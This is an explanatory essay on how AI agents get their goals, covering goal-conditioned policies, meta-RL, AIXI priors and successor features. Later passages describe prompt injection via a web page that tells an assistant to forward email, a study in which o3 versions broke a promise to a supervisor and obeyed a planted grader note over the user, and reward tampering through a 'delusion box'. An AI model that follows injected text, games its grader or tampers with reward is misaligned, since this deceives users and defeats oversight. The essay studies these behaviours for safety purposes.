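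The equivalence only turns a new goal into a set of new states, so we also can't use it to predict what an agent will do with that goal. A policy can be optimal in every state it trained on and do anything in the others, which is how Shah's lookup table could be perfect at tic-tac-toe and hopeless at the reversed game.

Finally, calling g a goal does not change the mathematics. If a lamp in the corridor is red when the prize is at the top, we could call the lamp an instruction or a clue, and the decision process would be the same.

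### What can serve as a goal

The simplest goal is a target state, like the pattern of bits. Often only part of the state matters, so the goal is a shorter vector, such as the box's three target coordinates. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhu and Zhang, 2022) surveys other kinds of goals, including target speeds, photographs of the desired result and sentences. Some agents take as their goal an amount of reward and a number of steps in which to collect it.

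Target states can't express everything people want. Matthews and colleagues give the example of washing the dishes, which many different states of a kitchen would satisfy. Their test environment, based on the video game Craftax, generates a new world for every episode, so the agent never sees the same observation twice and a target observation would be useless. They define goals as conditions instead, such as standing next to a tree or owning a diamond pickaxe.

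Some goals concern the path as well as the end. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, can express these. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) tested agents, without further training, on formulas such as this one:

¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f))))

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and U means "until". To satisfy the formula, the agent must avoid a until it reaches b, then avoid c until it reaches d, then avoid e until it reaches f. It has to track its progress through the formula, because the right move from the same location can be different before and after it reaches b.

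Goals written as sentences cover the widest range of tasks. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers train many such models to follow instructions. In the notation of goal-conditioned policies, g is the instruction, s is everything else the model has received, such as the conversation so far, files and web pages, and a is the next token. A series of tokens can form an answer or a command to another program. A user can ask the same model for a translation, then a bug fix, then a travel plan, without any change to its parameters.

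Training usually starts with examples of good responses to instructions and often continues with reinforcement learning, in which the reward depends on how well a response satisfies the instruction. As with the robot arm, something has to compute r(s, a, g) during training, but the deployed model needs only the instruction. Computing the reward is harder than for the robot arm. A program can measure the distance from a box to its target or run tests on code, but a person or another model has to judge a summary.

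The same approach extends to robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes language as "an intuitive interface for specifying goals" for such systems.

### Goals outside the training range

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says that a policy that takes the goal as input should generalize better to unseen goals than one that imitates an expert pursuing a fixed reward. Recent experiments suggest that this depends on how far the new goals are from the training goals and on what the designers built in.

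In *Bilinear Flow Policy*, Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on demonstrations of manipulation tasks and then gave them goals outside the demonstrated range. A standard goal-conditioned policy succeeded on 30% of attempts. Their method succeeded on 79%, and on 97% when the goals were within the range. On two physical-robot tasks with unseen goals, the standard policy succeeded 18% of the time and theirs 50%.

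One method finds a training example, computes how the new situation differs from it, and predicts the action from the example and the difference together. Suppose the demonstrations covered targets up to 10 centimeters away and the new target is at 14. The policy can treat the new target as a 9-centimeter example plus a difference of 5 centimeters. Training covered both, because it included targets at 9 centimeters and comparisons between examples 5 centimeters apart.

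When Jung and colleagues instead gave the standard policy a bigger, more powerful network, its success on unseen goals fell from 30% to 20%, although every version they trained succeeded at least 94% of the time on goals within the training range. Success on familiar goals is therefore weak evidence of success on new ones. The method requires goals to be short vectors and doesn't yet work with images or sentences.

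Distance is another way for a goal to be new. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent that has practised only nearby goals can reach distant ones. Their agents estimate a distance d between states and choose actions that reduce the distance to the goal. They proved that if d obeys the triangle inequality,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g),

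then an agent that acts optimally for every pair of states less than some distance c apart acts optimally for every pair. The proof works by doubling. An agent heading for a goal twice as far away can take the same action as if it were heading for a waypoint w halfway there, which it already knows how to reach. The same argument then extends the range from 2c to 4c, and so on.

The theorem assumes that the agent is optimal for nearby goals everywhere, so it applies to new combinations of familiar places but not to unfamiliar ones. Learned distances are only approximate. In a simple navigation task, the best method kept about 80% of its success rate each time the distance doubled, while other methods kept about 50%. If those rates held, the best method would keep about half of its success rate at eight times the distance, and the others would keep about an eighth. Myers and colleagues also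 trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals up to 10 meters away, and no method generalized perfectly to longer distances.

In *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents trained on goals in one quarter of a workspace did worse across the whole workspace than agents trained on all of it. With this restricted training, a network with built-in rotational symmetry did better than one without. In all three cases, the improvement came from an assumption about how goals relate to each other, so it should occur only where that assumption holds.

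The range of goals is less clearly defined for robots that take instructions in words. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) reports results for two models on five manipulation tasks that were not among the 45 used in training. After reinforcement learning on the training tasks, one model's success rate on the five new tasks rose from about 50% to 69.9%, and the other's from about 41% to 59.3%.

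### How goal inputs fail

Some goals can't be expressed in the input an agent takes. The robot arm that takes three coordinates can put a box anywhere within reach, but nobody can ask it to move the box quietly. The network with 512 outputs has no output for a 513th goal. Language removes most of these limits, but some goals are easier to recognize than to describe. Someone who can't explain what makes a melody good may still be able to rate melodies, and those ratings can convey the goal to an agent as reward.

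A goal can also fit the input but have little effect on what the agent does. *LangForce* (2026) compared a robot model trained without instructions with one that received them. On 24 household tasks, the model without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time and the model with them 47.8%. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the camera image was usually enough to identify the task. Like Shah's two players, the models performed about equally well on familiar tasks.

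Some robot models largely ignore changes to their instructions. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a model that had learned to put salad dressing in a basket made almost the same movements when the instruction was "xxx". It also reached for the salad dressing when the bottle wasn't there. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), models asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, still tended to reach for the original object.

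More recent studies suggest that robot models do respond to instructions, but often in the wrong way. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested six models by moving the target or requesting a different object. Some went to the same place whatever the instruction. Others reached for the place where the requested object had been during training, even after the experimenters had moved it. In one of these models, the link between the words and the camera image was already guiding the arm, but a more direct path from the words to the movements overrode it.

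*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that two models reacted strongly to directional words and to empty instructions, but much less to instructions that mentioned absent objects.

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), altered instructions often triggered a different behavior learned in training that didn't satisfy the request. After choosing the wrong object, the robot could still track that object as it moved. This resembles goal misgeneralization, which *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as competent pursuit of an unintended goal in unfamiliar conditions. It is harder to notice than clumsiness because the robot looks competent.

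An agent may also correctly read a goal set by someone who has no right to set it. Suppose a user asks an assistant built on a language model to summarize a web page, and the page contains an instruction for assistants to forward the user's email to a stranger. If the model follows that instruction, whoever wrote the page has retargeted the agent without changing its parameters or its reward. This is called prompt injection, and it is possible because the model receives instructions and observations both as text and must work out which is which. The robot arm doesn't have this weakness, because writing a new destination on the box won't change the three coordinates that specify where to put it.

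Users often want an assistant to follow a recipe or carry out the tasks in a file, so an assistant that ignored every instruction in a document would be much less useful. The model has to infer whether the user wants a document's instructions followed. Developers mark which text comes from the operator or the user and train models to give that text priority. But these marks are also inputs to the network, and how reliably it follows them depends on its training. Developers can limit the damage from mistakes by requiring a person's approval before the agent sends email or spends money, although this also interrupts the user for legitimate requests.

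## Agents that learn the goal from reward

An operator can convey a goal through reward, for example by rating the melodies an agent writes. If the operator's taste later changes, an agent that receives ratings while it runs can adapt, but an agent that used them only in training will keep writing for the old taste until someone retrains it.

### Working out the task from rewards

Suppose an agent faces one of several tasks and doesn't know which. It starts with a prior p(w), which gives each possible task w a probability, and then sees a history of states s, actions a and rewards r. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, give the rule for updating its belief. If all the tasks start in the same way, the rule is

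p(w | history) ∝ p(w) × Π_k P(s_{k+1} | s_k, a_k, w) R(r_k | s_k, a_k, s_{k+1}, w)

Here P is the probability of each move the agent saw, and R is the probability of each reward, assuming that w is the task. The sign ∝ means that the agent scales the results to add up to 1. If the tasks differ only in their rewards, P is the same for all of them and cancels out, so only the rewards change the belief. The agent's policy doesn't appear in the formula because the agent chose its actions without knowing w, so the choices themselves carry no information about w. The agent can therefore learn just as well from actions chosen by another policy.

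Suppose one end of the five-cell corridor gives a reward of 1 in 80% of episodes and the other end does so in 20%. The agent starts out considering both ends equally likely to be the good one, then walks to the bottom and gets no reward. That result has a probability of 0.2 if the bottom is the good end and 0.8 if the top is, so the odds are now 4 to 1 in favor of the top. A second trip to the bottom without a reward would make them 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%.

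A trip to either end is equally informative here, so the agent can simply go to the end that looks better. Usually the agent has to give up some reward to get information. Suppose it knows that the bottom pays 0.6 in every episode, and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the top always pays 1 and a three-in-four chance that it never pays. With n episodes left, staying at the bottom earns 0.6n. Trying the top once and then sticking with the better end earns, on average,

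0.25 + (n − 1)(0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6) = 0.25 + 0.7(n − 1)

This is more than 0.6n if at least five episodes remain. If four or fewer remain, the agent should never check what is at the top.

An agent is Bayes-optimal if it always makes this trade in the best way given its prior. Computing the best choice is rarely feasible, because the agent has to consider everything it might learn and what it would do next in each case. A common shortcut is Thompson sampling. The agent picks one task at random according to its current belief, acts for an episode as if that were the real task, then updates its belief and picks again.

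Thompson sampling can waste a lot of time. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of an agent that has to find a goal somewhere on a circle around its starting point. If there are eight possible spots and only the right one gives a reward, a Thompson sampler walks to one spot and stays there until the episode ends, so it needs 4.5 episodes on average to find the goal. A Bayes-optimal agent walks out to the circle and then around it, so it always finds the goal in the first episode if the episode is long enough. The Thompson sampler never searches this way because it always acts as if it knows where the goal is, and an agent that knew would go straight there.

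How much an agent should explore also depends on when its rewards start to count. Beck and colleagues distinguish between applications that allow some practice episodes whose rewards don't count and those where the agent has to perform well from its first step. Such practice episodes encourage the agent to try riskier experiments.

### A prior that prevents exploration

AIXI does this kind of inference, treating every computable environment as a possible task, and it explores whenever it expects the information to be worth the lost reward. That expectation depends on its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad prior can stop AIXI from exploring at all.

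Their construction starts with any computable policy π, such as "always walk down", and with ξ, an ordinary universal mixture that gives some weight to every computable environment. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν pays 0 forever. They then give AIXI the prior

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. They call this the dogmatic prior. It is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight.

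As long as the agent follows π, its observations can't change the relative weights of ν and ξ, because both make identical predictions. The agent keeps giving ν a probability of 1/(1 + ε), about 99% if ε = 0.01. On a scale where future reward lies between 0 and 1, any departure from π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099, since the agent is 99% sure that departing leads to no future reward. The agent will therefore follow π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

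If an operator tries to retarget this agent by moving the prize from the bottom of the corridor to the top, but leaves a reward worth 0.05 on this scale at the bottom, the agent will keep collecting the 0.05 and never discover the prize. Making the prize bigger won't help, because the agent never sees it. The operator would have to cut the reward at the bottom until the agent expects almost nothing from going there and, as Leike put it in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), "does not have much to lose".

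AIXI can get stuck in the same way pulling one lever of a slot machine, or repeating any loop of actions that gives some reward. In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the policy π predicts only every third bit correctly, the dogmatic prior can keep AIXI's score at one third, although random guessing would score one half.

The choice of reference machine determines both the prior and the weights in the universal intelligence score. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run any program written for the ordinary machine with about seven extra bits. An AIXI built on a dogmatic machine can score close to the minimum on an ordinary machine. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some machine gives a score close to the maximum. The score therefore favors responsiveness to new rewards only if the reference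 machine is sensible.

Leike and Hutter fairly call their machines unnatural, since nobody would choose one by accident, but they also point out that no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In some restricted settings, a bad choice of machine does no lasting harm. For example, if a Bayes-optimal agent knows that it is in a Markov decision process where it can always get back to any state, no mistake is permanent, and the agent eventually acts optimally if it looks far enough ahead.

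Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as one way to do this. An agent that sometimes acts as if ξ were true would eventually walk up the corridor. But Leike and Hutter warn that one such method, BayesExp, requires the agent to try actions that it believes are probably very harmful or dangerous. To be certain of noticing every new reward, an agent has to try those actions too.

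### When the reward changes partway through

The updating formula assumes that the task stays the same. If the task changes, the agent's old evidence becomes misleading, and an agent with more of it takes longer to adapt.

Suppose the bottom of the noisy corridor is the good end for 100 episodes. The agent visits it each time and receives a reward 80 times. Each rewarded visit multiplies the odds in favor of the bottom by 4 and each unrewarded visit divides them by 4, so the odds reach 4⁶⁰ to 1. Then the operator makes the top the good end. The agent now receives a reward at the bottom only 20% of the time, but it will need about 100 more visits there, as many as it made before the change, to bring the odds back to even.

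If rewards were certain instead of noisy, one reward at the bottom would rule out the top completely. Every remaining hypothesis would then give an unrewarded visit to the bottom zero probability, so if one happened after the change, Bayes' rule would give no answer.

Both problems come from leaving change out of the hypotheses. If the agent assumes that the good end switches with probability h before each episode, it can adjust its belief b that the bottom is the good end:

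b ← (1 − h)b + h(1 − b)

With h = 1%, the agent starts each episode at most 99% sure which end is good, however long its record. Even after a long run of rewards at the bottom, three unrewarded visits in a row are enough to make it favor the top. But when the bottom is still the good end, any three visits have a 0.8% chance of all going unrewarded, and the agent may then leave by mistake.

AIXI doesn't need a special rule for this, because its hypotheses already include environments that change. A program in which the prize moves after 100 episodes might be ten bits longer than one in which it never moves, so it starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The two make the same predictions until the move. After that, each unrewarded visit to the bottom is four times as likely under the longer program, which is two bits of evidence for it. Five more unrewarded visits than rewarded ones would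 give the two programs equal weight, however many episodes came before the move.

### Training agents to infer their task

Exact inference is impractical for most real agents, so researchers train networks to approximate it. In meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, an agent practises on many tasks so it can later learn a new one quickly. Beck and colleagues describe a robot chef that trains in many kitchens and then has to find the pots and spices in an unfamiliar one. In their circle example, an agent trained this way finds the goal within a few episodes, while an ordinary learning algorithm starting from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of steps.

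The simplest method is RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016. It uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from each step to the next. The network receives the current state, its last action and its last reward. The trainer keeps the memory over several episodes of one task and clears it before the next task. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the network's parameters to increase the total reward over all the episodes of a task.

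In the corridor, a network that walks down, gets no reward and walks down again earns less than one that tries the top next, so training favors parameters that make the network react to a missing reward. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network adapts to each new task entirely through its memory. It can do this only because reward is one of its inputs. A policy for a partly hidden world doesn't usually receive its reward as an observation, but Beck and colleagues point out that the agent here has no other way to learn an unknown reward function.

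RL² doesn't represent its belief about the task explicitly. Humplik and colleagues add a second network that does, by predicting the task from the history so far. The designer knows where the goal is in every practice episode, so the network can learn from the right answers during training. Suppose a certain history occurs in 100 practice episodes, and the prize is at the top in 80 of them. Training penalizes the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the right answer, so its average penalty is lowest when it predicts an 80% chance that the prize is at the top. This is the Bayesian answer, and the network can learn it without applying Bayes' rule. The policy takes the current state and the belief network's internal summary as inputs. After training, the agent isn't given the answers and has to rely on what it observes.

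Humplik and colleagues trained their agents on 100 tasks and tested them on 1,000 others. The extra network sped up learning, and the agents found the Bayes-optimal way to search. They also solved problems that required remembering information for more than 100 steps.

VariBAD (Zintgraf et al., 2020) does not need labels identifying the true task. It trains one network to summarize the history as a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, and another to predict states and rewards from those numbers. The summary can predict rewards well only if it captures what distinguishes one task from another. The policy receives the whole distribution, including the uncertainty about the task, so it can learn when exploring is worthwhile.

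The training tasks act as the agent's prior. A network trained only with prizes at the two ends of a corridor may never look in the middle. If the prize also stayed in place throughout every practice task, training never rewarded the network for abandoning a conclusion, and it may be as slow to notice a change as the agent with 100 episodes of old evidence. Beck and colleagues write that meta-RL agents learn new tasks faster but need far more training, and that their learning methods may work less well on tasks unlike those they practised on.

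### Games without instructions

Language models can also learn from reward without changing their parameters. In *Reward Is Enough: LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners*, Song and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave models a problem with all their earlier answers and the numerical score each had received. The answers improved as the models saw more scored answers. The text input served as the models' memory, much as the recurrent network's internal state does in RL². The models also saw a description of the problem, so the scores were not their only information about the goal.

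ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, comes closer to a test without a goal input, because the player is "never told the objective nor provided instructions" (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. It has to discover what these actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

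The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline. A model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score, but it loses points for trying things at random. The baseline was originally the second-best human tester. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* replaced it with one closer to typical human play, because the old baseline depended too much on luck.

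When ARC Prize (2026) launched the games in March, it reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the best AI systems. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and used its own shorthand to keep track of them.

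Each model's score varies greatly with what information it retains. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. In the other setup, the software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The September results come from ARC Prize, and the December results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Own notes only | Earlier reasoning preserved |
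|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard setup, 81.2%. An agent that infers its task from experience needs to retain that experience to do it well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which preserving reasoning and condensing long histories roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score without changing the model. With these settings, it finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup.

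*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that keeps its beliefs in files. Its agents try short sequences of actions to test hypotheses about a game, then write down the rules they confirmed, the hypotheses they ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. These files serve as the belief p(w | history), in words instead of probabilities. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training any parameters on the test games.

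These results are strong evidence that current models can discover goals nobody has told them, but weaker evidence that they learn those goals from reward. The games reward a player only for finishing a level, and the designers checked that a million random moves wouldn't finish any level after the first. On those later levels, a player therefore needs a good guess about the goal before it gets any reward, and it has to base that guess on earlier levels, how the game looks and how things move. The games also don't reverse a goal the player has already learned, so a perfect score wouldn't show how quickly a model would notice such a change.

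### Reward that only the trainer sees

Retraining works differently. In a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, the trainer lets the policy act and then adjusts its parameters θ:

θ ← θ + αG ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

G is the total reward that followed action a, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The gradient ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. If G is large and positive, the policy becomes much more likely to repeat the action. This update rule uses reward, but the policy π_θ(a | s) takes only the state as input.

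Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people often overlook this and assume an agent trained with reward must want reward. On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded actions. Those computations might concern coins, exits or pleasing a user, and needn't involve reward. If the operator moves the corridor's prize after training, even a thousand unrewarded episodes won't change the always-down policy, because nothing connects the missing reward to the policy's actions.

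Retraining can also give an agent a goal the operator didn't intend. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. This is called goal misgeneralization. Training didn't prevent it because getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward in every training level, so G was the same and the update rule changed the parameters in the same way whichever goal the trainer intended. The agent's behavior in new levels depended on which pattern the network learned more easily.

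The agent did much better when the coin was in a random place in even a small fraction of the training levels. An operator who retrains an agent therefore needs cases where the intended goal and its likely substitutes require different actions. Such cases are easy to create with a coin, but much harder to create when the intended goal is an honest answer and the substitute is an answer that looks honest to the person or program giving the reward.

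An agent that receives its reward as an input doesn't necessarily learn to use it. In an experiment that Shah and colleagues described in 2022, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order. During training, another player always showed it the order, and it learned to follow that player. The researchers then replaced that player with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent could observe that its reward was now negative, but it kept following. An RL² agent learns to use its reward input because it can't do well in training without it. This agent had always done well by following, so it never needed to use its reward input.

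### Telling a model what its grader wants

A model can also learn about reward in a third way, from text that describes it. Large language models contain a lot of information about how developers train them, including that a grader, usually a program or another model, scores their work. A model could learn to predict what the grader will reward and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that simply does what they want.

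Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They wrote fictional articles, papers and textbook passages stating, for example, that the grader rewards one style of code while users prefer another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If f is one of the two styles, their measure is

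grader gap = rate of f when the grader likes f and users don't − rate of f when users like f and the grader doesn't

Comparing two copies matters because the documents could make a model use a style more often just by mentioning it. That effect should be about equal in both copies and cancel out in the subtraction. As a check, the method was tested on models trained to flatter a particular party (users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership), and it correctly identified which party each model had learned to please.

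They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against developers instead, so the models weren't just becoming more obedient to everyone.

The clearest result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew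 from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two versions.

These results limit how far Turner's argument applies. Training doesn't have to produce a model that pursues reward, but it can if the model knows about graders. Changing what such a model believes about reward would also be a new way to retarget it. The late version of o3 changed its behavior because of a belief about reward, without needing any reward under the new rule.

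An operator can sometimes redirect such a model with a single sentence about what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the shorter write-up by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), describes a case where a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. The input also contained what looked like a stray note describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4. For this model, the description of the reward worked as a goal input and took priority over the user's request.

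But a statement in the prompt is unreliable, because a model may find a claim about its grader implausible or suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the beliefs into the models instead. When GPT-5.5 saw a stated conflict between the grader and the user, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. Another model also chose the user's preference, but it was still seeking reward, because it thought graders would really reward that choice. To redirect a reward-seeker, an operator has to change what it believes will be rewarded, and a statement in the prompt may not do that.

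The operator also has to know why the model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might want the grader's approval for its own sake or only to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding further training that would change it. The second kind would stop following the grader if it came to believe grades no longer had consequences. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible. Models with these motivations could behave alike during training but respond differently to the same sentence about reward.

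The o3 versions in this study had no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues chose the example with the odd number because it was striking. The experiments don't measure how often released models act this way, but they show that an outsider who can write something convincing about a model's grader might be able to redirect the model, much like someone who hides instructions in a web page.

### Tampering with the reward

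An agent that pursues reward might also find a way to control the reward. Legg and Hutter put reward in the environment so that the agent couldn't give itself the maximum. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, argued that this isn't enough, because an agent can act on its environment, including the channel that carries the reward.

In one thought experiment, a "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent's inputs. The agent can program the box with any function d, so when the world produces an observation and reward o, the agent receives d(o). An agent that maximizes the reward it receives will choose a d that always outputs the highest possible reward. If doing the task would earn 0.7 per step and the box delivers 1, the agent gains 0.3 on every step from then on. The operator can then no longer redirect the agent through reward, because the agent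 receives 1 whatever the operator rewards.

A built-in goal doesn't solve this problem if the agent judges success by its observations. Ring and Orseau argued that an agent whose goal is to observe a certain result would program the box to show it that result, and an agent whose goal is to predict its observations would use the box to make them predictable. In their analysis, only an agent that seeks knowledge about the world had a reason to leave the box alone, because using it would hide the world from the agent.

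The argument applies most directly to agents like AIXI, which plan to maximize their future reward. A trained policy that never tried such a box during training got no reward for using it, so on Turner's account it won't necessarily try to use one later. A reward-seeking language model is more worrying, since it could work out from general knowledge that tampering would increase its reward. Højmark and colleagues mention trying to seize the reward process as the extreme form of reward-seeking.

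Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied that the agent should judge the world instead of its inputs. It would use its observations to infer a model of the environment, then use the model to compute how good things are. Suppose such an agent in the middle of the corridor considers programming the box to show it the prize. Its model includes the box, so it predicts that it would see a prize while still standing in the middle cell. Since it values reaching the prize rather than seeing one, it has no reason to program the box.

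This removes the incentive only if the model is accurate and the agent's values refer to the right things in it. As Hibbard acknowledged, the designer has to describe in advance what to look for in a model that the agent hasn't learned yet, so the method can't work in arbitrary environments. It therefore gives up some of the generality that led Legg and Hutter to use reward. To send the agent to the top of the corridor, an operator would also have to change the description of what it values, because rewarding it there would no longer be enough.

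## Agents that turn reward samples into a goal input

An agent that learns its goal from reward can encode what it has learned as a list of numbers and pass the list to a goal-conditioned policy. To change the objective, the operator changes only the reward, and the policy receives the new objective as a goal input.

### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features, which are measurements of what happened in that step:

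r = φ · w

Here φ is the list of features and w the list of weights. For a kitchen robot, the features might be plates washed, meals cooked and electricity used. The weights express the operator's priorities, and changing them doesn't change how the kitchen works.

For each policy π it has learned, the agent stores the successor features:

ψ^π(s, a) = E_π[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … | s, a]

ψ is the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. It is a value function that predicts plates, meals and electricity instead of reward, so the agent can learn it with ordinary reinforcement learning methods. The value of the policy under any weights w is ψ · w.

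Suppose the robot doesn't know w and observes three steps, with no noise in the rewards:

- It washes a plate by hand, so φ = (1, 0, 0), and gets a reward of 2.
- It cooks a meal with one unit of electricity, so φ = (0, 1, 1), and gets 4.
- It washes a plate and cooks a meal with three units, so φ = (1, 1, 3), and gets 4.

The hand-washed plate gives w₁ = 2. The two steps with cooking give w₂ + w₃ = 4 and w₂ + 3w₃ = 2, so w₃ = −1 and w₂ = 5. These three observations are enough because they are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Washing three plates by hand would have revealed only w₁.

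The robot can now re-evaluate everything it knows how to do.

| Stored behavior | ψ | Value if w = (2, 5, −1) | Value if w = (2, 5, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash up | (6, 0, 1) | 11 | 9 |
| Cook | (0, 4, 4) | 16 | 8 |
| Some of each | (3, 2, 3) | 13 | 7 |

Cooking is best at first. If the operator triples the penalty for electricity, washing up becomes best, and the robot can calculate this without any practice once it knows the new weights. If it knows that only the electricity weight has changed, it can find the new value from one step that uses electricity. If any of the weights might have changed, it needs three new observations. With noisy rewards it needs more, and it estimates w by least squares, choosing the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between φ · w and the rewards it received.

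### Combining stored behaviors

The robot doesn't have to pick one stored behavior and stick with it. In generalized policy improvement, the agent evaluates every action under every stored policy, and takes the action with the highest value it finds:

π(s) = argmax_a max_i ψ^{π_i}(s, a) · w

Barreto and colleagues proved that, if the stored values are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well as every stored policy from every state. If the values are wrong by up to ε, it may do worse than the best of them, but by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

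The combined policy can do something that none of the stored policies do. Suppose an agent in the five-cell corridor has stored only "always up" and "always down", and the operator starts giving a reward of −1 at both ends. In the upper middle cell, going up gives an immediate reward of −1. Going down and then following either stored policy gives a discounted return of −0.81, because the agent reaches an end two steps later. So it goes down. In the lower middle cell it goes up for the same reason. Both stored policies would go straight to an end, but the agent repeats this calculation at every step, so it never reaches either end and never receives the negative reward.

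This won't always find the best policy, but a second theorem limits the loss according to the distance between the new weights and the closest weights for which the agent has stored an optimal policy. The limit is loose because it multiplies that distance by the size of the largest feature vector and by 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.9.

The experiments were more encouraging than the theorem. In one, an agent moved through four rooms collecting objects whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps, over 250 tasks. It estimated w from the rewards it received and earned more than twice as much per task as an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning. In another, a simulated arm had to reach one of 12 targets, and the experimenters gave the agent w directly, as a list with a 1 for the current target. The agent trained on four targets and also got better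 at reaching the other eight.

The agent inferred its goal from reward in the four rooms experiment and took it as an input in the arm experiment, but chose actions the same way in both. Barreto and colleagues compare their value function to a universal value function approximator (UVFA) with the reward weights w as the goal.

Someone still has to choose the features. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* that the rewards from earlier tasks can serve as features for later ones. They also extended the guarantee to rewards that are not exactly a weighted sum of the features. The possible loss then grows with the gap between the true reward and the closest weighted sum.

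### One policy for every reward

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced forward-backward representations, which need neither hand-picked features nor a library of separate policies. The agent trains without any reward, by observing what its actions do. It learns two functions, each of which outputs a list of d numbers. B(s′) is an embedding of the state s′, a summary of it as a place to end up. F(s, a, z) summarizes where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy π_z. Training adjusts them so that

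F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′) ≈ expected discounted visits to s′

where ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs in the training data. When a reward function r arrives, the agent computes a task vector by averaging the embeddings, weighted by reward:

z = E_{s∼ρ}[r(s) B(s)]

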